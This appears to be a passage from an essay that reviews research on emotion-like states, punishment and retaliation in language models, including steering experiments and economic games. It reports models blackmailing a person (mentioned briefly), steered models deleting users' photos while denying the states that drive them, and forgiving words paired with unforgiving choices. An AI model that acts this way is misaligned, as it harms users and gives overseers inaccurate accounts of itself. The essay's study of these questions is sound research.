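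The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross raise a different objection in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026). In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts long enough to shape a whole episode of behavior. Anthropic's study showed that the vectors change what Claude writes and chooses, but not that they reorganize how it processes information in this way. This is a good reason not to equate the vectors with human emotions. The objection matters less to someone the model is blackmailing, who only needs to know what the model will do. Duration does matter for revenge, because if the model's emotion-like state lasts for only one sentence, an opponent has little reason to fear retaliation next month.

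### States that models do not report

An opponent might ask a model whether it is in a state like anger. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether models can report a state that researchers have induced in them. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had recently described a "pain" direction in open models. Ferrara added it to the activity of three models while they did ordinary tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed.

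The models almost never reported being in pain. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never did so in 2,880 steered trials. Yet a simple classifier could tell injected pain from injected sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, using the models' activity just before they answered. The models could also learn to name the state correctly with a little extra training, so the information was available to them. Keeping the pain direction active during the question made little difference at about the strength used in the original work.

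The state also affected what the models did. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B never deleted a user's photographs when it could turn on a desk lamp instead. It deleted them in 80 to 83 percent of trials when steered toward pain and in 16 to 29 percent when steered toward sadness. But when the alternative was a button that did nothing, one version of the model deleted the photographs as often under sadness as under pain.

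Ferrara's results are independent evidence that changing an emotion-related direction can change a model's choices, which *Gemotions* could not clearly show. But Ferrara created the states artificially, in models much smaller than the leading ones, so the results do not show how often models enter such states on their own. A model that denies being in pain may be in a state that changes its behavior, so its denial is poor evidence about that state. We cannot tell from either the state or the denial whether the model feels pain or anything else.

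Because the models don't report these states, an opponent trying to deter an agent cannot rely on the agent's own account of its temper. The agent's other writing may reveal more. In Ferrara's study, an unsteered model recognized pain in 15 to 79 percent of the answers written under strong pain steering, depending on which model had written them. An opponent might likewise detect anger from an agent's tone, but a calm agent can be told to write angrily.

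## Whether language models punish and retaliate

An opponent who can't find out by asking whether an AI agent will retaliate can still watch how it behaves. Researchers have tested language models in many of the games that economists use to study anger in people. To protect itself as the vengeful defender does, an agent would have to retaliate against whoever harmed it, even when doing so leaves it worse off, and reliably enough that attackers expect it. Most of the experiments test only some of these conditions.

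### Paying to punish a stranger

The largest study, *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), compared how 4,068 model agents and 1,159 people punish others as onlookers. In its game, two players earn 30 points together, and the first player keeps between 15 and 20 of them. An observer, who has 10 points, can give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The second player gains nothing from this. Each round involves a new pair, so the observer cannot teach anyone to behave better next time.

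The observers included 1,017 copies of each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (a version from January 2024), o3-mini (January 2025), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025). All four are now old for language models. Liu and colleagues told each copy to play one of the real participants, and gave it that person's age, gender and scores on traits such as sensitivity to injustice.

All four models punished more often than people did, and o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds. People punished more when the split was more unequal and less when punishment was more expensive. The models treated a 16–14 split almost as harshly as a 20–10 split, and price affected their decisions less. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive.

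An observer who gives up 9 points to punish a 16–14 split destroys 25 points, 9 of its own and 16 of the other player's, because that player took one point more than an even share. This makes sense only if the observer values each point the other player loses at 0.56 or more of its own points, compared with the 0.25 implied by rejecting $4 out of $20 in the ultimatum game. By this measure the models look very vengeful, but people could exchange their points for a little money, and a model has no use for points. When a model punishes regardless of how many points it must give up, the reason may be that losing them is not a real sacrifice.

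Observers like these could be a strong deterrent if the first player knew about them. A player who takes 16 instead of 15 gains 1 point but would lose all 16 if punished, so the equal split is better on average if the chance of punishment is above about 6 percent. For a player who takes 20, the threshold is 25 percent. Liu and colleagues could not test deterrence because they fixed every split in advance, so no first player was making a choice.

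### What asking about emotion does

Players in the main study also rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt after seeing the split and again after deciding whether to punish. The worse they said they felt about the split, the more they punished. After adjusting for the price of punishment, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 in o3-mini, −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 in DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 in people and −0.10 in GPT-3.5. All the models except GPT-3.5 also reported that their mood improved more after punishing than after choosing not to, as we would expect of someone who gets satisfaction from revenge.

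An unequal split could separately produce a low rating and a decision to punish, so the correlation alone doesn't show that emotion caused the punishment. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking for ratings, and players punished less. Asking for ratings roughly doubled the odds of punishment in people and in o3-mini. It raised them more than fivefold in DeepSeek-R1, about elevenfold in DeepSeek-V3, and by much more still in GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models. They also argue that the models can't have merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text.

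The experiment shows only that asking a model to rate its feelings causes punishment, which is a weaker claim than that the feelings themselves cause it. After a model rates its feelings at −80, punishment is a natural continuation of the text, because people who say they are outraged often go on to punish someone. A model could learn this pattern from its training text without having any emotional state that links the rating to the punishment. The model may also take the question as a hint that feelings ought to matter in this game.

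People might respond to such hints too, so Liu and colleagues had another group of people enter the answers to simple sums on the same kind of grid. The sums did not increase punishment, which suggests that the emotional content of the question matters for people. This control was most needed for the models, but Liu and colleagues did not report it for them.

The differences between the models also fit the causal claim badly. If asking the models to rate their feelings strengthened a feeling that leads to punishment, it should have had the largest effect on the models whose feelings best predicted punishment. The order was exactly the reverse, from o3-mini, with the strongest correlation and the smallest effect, to GPT-3.5, with the weakest correlation and the largest effect. GPT-3.5 also reported unpleasant feelings after equal splits, so it's hard to see how its feelings about unfairness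 could explain the change. With only four models, the order could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the question changed how some of them understood the task.

Researchers could run a better test by letting the model write its rating and then secretly changing the number before the model decides whether to punish. If its punishments followed the altered number, the written rating would be causing them. Researchers could also test the internal state more directly by steering an emotion vector without asking the model about emotion.

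### Punishment without a record

Punishing unfairness between strangers and avenging harm to oneself have different requirements. An observer can follow a simple rule, such as "punish unequal splits", using only the information in front of it. An agent that retaliates over time has to know that someone harmed it, remember or work out who did it, and act on this after the harm is over. A model might therefore always punish unfairness between strangers but never retaliate for harm to itself. The reverse is also possible, as with a gangster who avenges every insult to himself but doesn't care how strangers treat each other.

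In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked for retaliation over time in six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, released in September 2024. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models played a public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every player got 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to each player for every token put in. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the other three players gained 1.2 in total. After seeing the contributions, players could spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took 3 from its target.

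When people play this game, punished free riders sometimes retaliate against the generous players they think punished them. Teo found no such pattern in the models. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next ranged from −0.13 to 0.12 across model sizes. Teo takes this to suggest that the models do not work out retaliation from round to round.

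However, the models had little opportunity to retaliate. Punishment was anonymous, and the prompt that Teo published for the punishment decision lists only the contributions in the current round, so a model would not know from it whether anyone had punished it in the previous round. Human players don't know who punished them either, but they remember being punished and can guess who did it. Teo's software also recorded a zero whenever it could not read a model's answer. Teo thinks this had little effect on the correlations, but scattered false zeros would tend to weaken them.

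Neither study really tested whether models retaliate, so the two don't conflict on that question. In *Outraged AI* nobody had harmed the observer, and in the public goods game the models apparently couldn't see the harm.

The studies disagree about whom models punish. The observers in *Outraged AI* punished selfish players, while the Qwen models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters directed more punishment at the players who contributed most. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more, as most people would. Teo regards this pattern as unstable, and the smaller models may have misunderstood the game. Punishing generous players gives no one a reason to be generous. In the human experiments, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but in the models it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

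### Retaliation in repeated games

Models behave very differently when they can see what an opponent has done to them. Before Payne simulated nuclear crises, he and Alloui-Cros tested models in seven tournaments of a simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma (*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, 2025). As in the earlier example of agents that learn to retaliate, each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. Every prompt included the recent moves in the match and an instruction to maximize total score.

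The last tournament included Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). Each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded how often each model cooperated after different results in the previous round. We can estimate from their figures how much an opponent would lose by defecting once and then cooperating until the model also cooperated.

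| Model | Cooperated after both had cooperated | Cooperated after the opponent exploited it | Cooperated after it exploited the opponent | Opponent's average later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 10.1 |

An opponent that defects once gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. It then loses 3 points in each round where it cooperates and the model defects. Claude forgives quickly, defecting for only about half a round on average, so the opponent comes out ahead. Gemini defects for more than three rounds on average, so the opponent loses more than it gained. These are rough estimates, since a model might treat a one-time cheat differently from its average opponent, but the difference between Claude and Gemini is large.

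Gemini's behavior would therefore deter an opponent who knew about it. But a calm agent trying to maximize its score might play the same way, so the behavior doesn't show that Gemini is vengeful. Defecting always scores higher in the current round, so retaliation requires no immediate sacrifice. Retaliation can lower the total score only by spoiling future cooperation, and it is useful because more rounds may follow.

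A tournament in which each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last supports this reading. Gemini cooperated on only 2.2 percent of its moves, and never after a round in which both players had cooperated. It defected because future rounds mattered little, whether or not anyone had provoked it. GPT-4o mini still cooperated on 95.7 percent of its moves and died out. Retaliation brings no later benefit in the deterrence game, so there is no reason to expect a score-maximizing Gemini to retaliate there.

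Payne and Alloui-Cros gave successful players more copies in the next phase of the tournament. In the last tournament, Claude went from four copies to five despite its forgiveness, while Gemini rose to six and GPT-4o mini fell to three. The three models cooperated on more than 92 percent of their moves, so few opponents tried to exploit Claude. The same forgiveness could have been disastrous in a population with more cheats.

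### Making models angry

Researchers can also look for a vengeful disposition by inducing anger in a model and checking whether it behaves as an angry person would. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 23 small models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. They steered the models toward anger and five other emotions, then had them make decisions in seven types of game, set in stories about diplomacy, computer-game warfare and ordinary jobs.

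Steering changed many decisions, but often not in the way studies of people would predict. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering toward an emotion moved the model's choices by an average of 39 percent of the possible range, while steering in a random direction moved them by 40 percent. Only the emotional steering shifted choices toward the predicted human response, by a net of about 6 percent of the range. Most of the change therefore seems to come from disturbing the model's activity rather than from any particular emotion.

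The clearest human-like effect was in the ultimatum game, where anger makes people more likely to reject low offers. For the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, the net shift in the human direction was 32 percent of the range when the model reasoned before answering, but Gemma 3 4B showed almost none. The game that most resembles a war is an auction in which the losing bidder also has to pay, and people often keep bidding to avoid wasting what they have already bid. In that game, the net shift was within about 2 percent of zero for 22 of the 23 models.

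In 18 of the 23 models, steering moved choices further when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Lin and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning gives an early bias more opportunities to build up. This result counts against the hope that an agent will calm down if it has time to think.

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tried to induce anger with text instead of steering. They had a model write a scene that would make someone angry, without naming the emotion, and left the scene in the conversation. The model then drew a hundred cards, choosing from four decks each time. Two decks paid more per card but lost money over time, while the other two paid less but made money.

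The main experiments used GPT-oss-20b and Qwen 3 4B, both from mid-2025, and the older Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On average, emotion made no significant difference to how well they played, but anger mattered in some cases. When GPT-oss-20b had started badly, anger slowed its move to the better decks. In the simplest agent design, anger made Qwen 2.5 7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, but it had the opposite effect on GPT-oss-20b.

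These results can't show vengefulness, because there is nobody to punish in a card game. But people believe angry threats partly because they expect an angry leader to care less about losses, and the results are relevant to that expectation. Ho and colleagues report a similar result in GPT-oss-20b, but an opponent could not assume that other models would react the same way.

### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

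A model's words can be a poor guide to what it will do. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5 7B toward altruism and forgiveness. Steering toward altruism worked much as intended. When the model had $100 to share with someone who could do nothing in return, it gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

In one of the games, as Sun and Zhang steered the model more strongly toward forgiveness, its choices became less forgiving, even though another model rated its answers as more forgiving. In this game, another player has taken an extra $15 from a pool that both were supposed to share equally, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. This is close to the deterrence game, because the model is the victim, punishing costs it money, and there are no later rounds in which it could benefit.

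The same thing happened when the model decided how much money to entrust to a player who had cheated it before. Under strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding trust and sent about $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it more often expressed sympathy for the other player and considered what it could gain by investing. Perhaps the steering captured how people *talk* about forgiveness, which often includes advice to restore trust slowly.

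These results come from one small model, but they give an attacker reason to doubt that a conciliatory agent will let an attack pass. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of how agents apologize to and compensate each other, notes that recent work on interacting agents has also found gaps between their commitments and their later decisions. Steering away from forgiveness had inconsistent effects, so Sun and Zhang did not find a reliable way to make the model more vengeful either.

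### What an opponent could foresee

Within a single experiment, models can be easier to predict than people. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a player would punish, based on the split, the cost of punishing and the player's reported emotions. It correctly predicted 88 to 99 percent of the models' decisions and 77 percent of people's. An attacker who could predict retaliation this well would have good reason to take the threat of it seriously.

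But a change to the prompt can change a model's disposition. DeepSeek-V3 punished much less when nobody asked about its feelings, and an opponent usually can't see what an agent's owner has asked it. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found similar sensitivity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024. Mistral Large defected more when the payoffs were larger, while GPT-4o tended to defect less. When the prompts were in Vietnamese, even cooperative pairings of GPT-4o and Mistral Large strongly favored defection. People's anger depends on circumstances too, but their character doesn't usually change with the language they negotiate in.

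Gemini's play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is therefore the best evidence of retaliation that an opponent could foresee. After being exploited, it cooperated no more than 11 percent of the time in any tournament with the 2.5 Flash version. GPT-4o mini was less consistent, cooperating after exploitation 16 percent of the time in one tournament and 47 percent in another with the same prompt and chance of the match ending. The best evidence that models will punish at a loss to themselves is *Outraged AI*, though the loss was only in points and the victim was someone else. The steering and mood experiments mostly show how easily researchers can change a model's choices.

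When retaliating would leave the victim worse off, deterrence needs a victim that will retaliate anyway and an opponent that can predict this. No study here combines the two. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a game that could help test whether models punish at a loss. In this "harmony game", a player always does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The study uses it to check whether models understand the incentives, since a model that defects may only be reacting to superficial cues such as the other player's bad reputation. But a vengeful player that understood the game might also defect, to hurt an opponent that had harmed it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask the model beforehand what it would lose by defecting, and compare how it treats opponents that have harmed it with how it treats opponents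 that only have a bad reputation.
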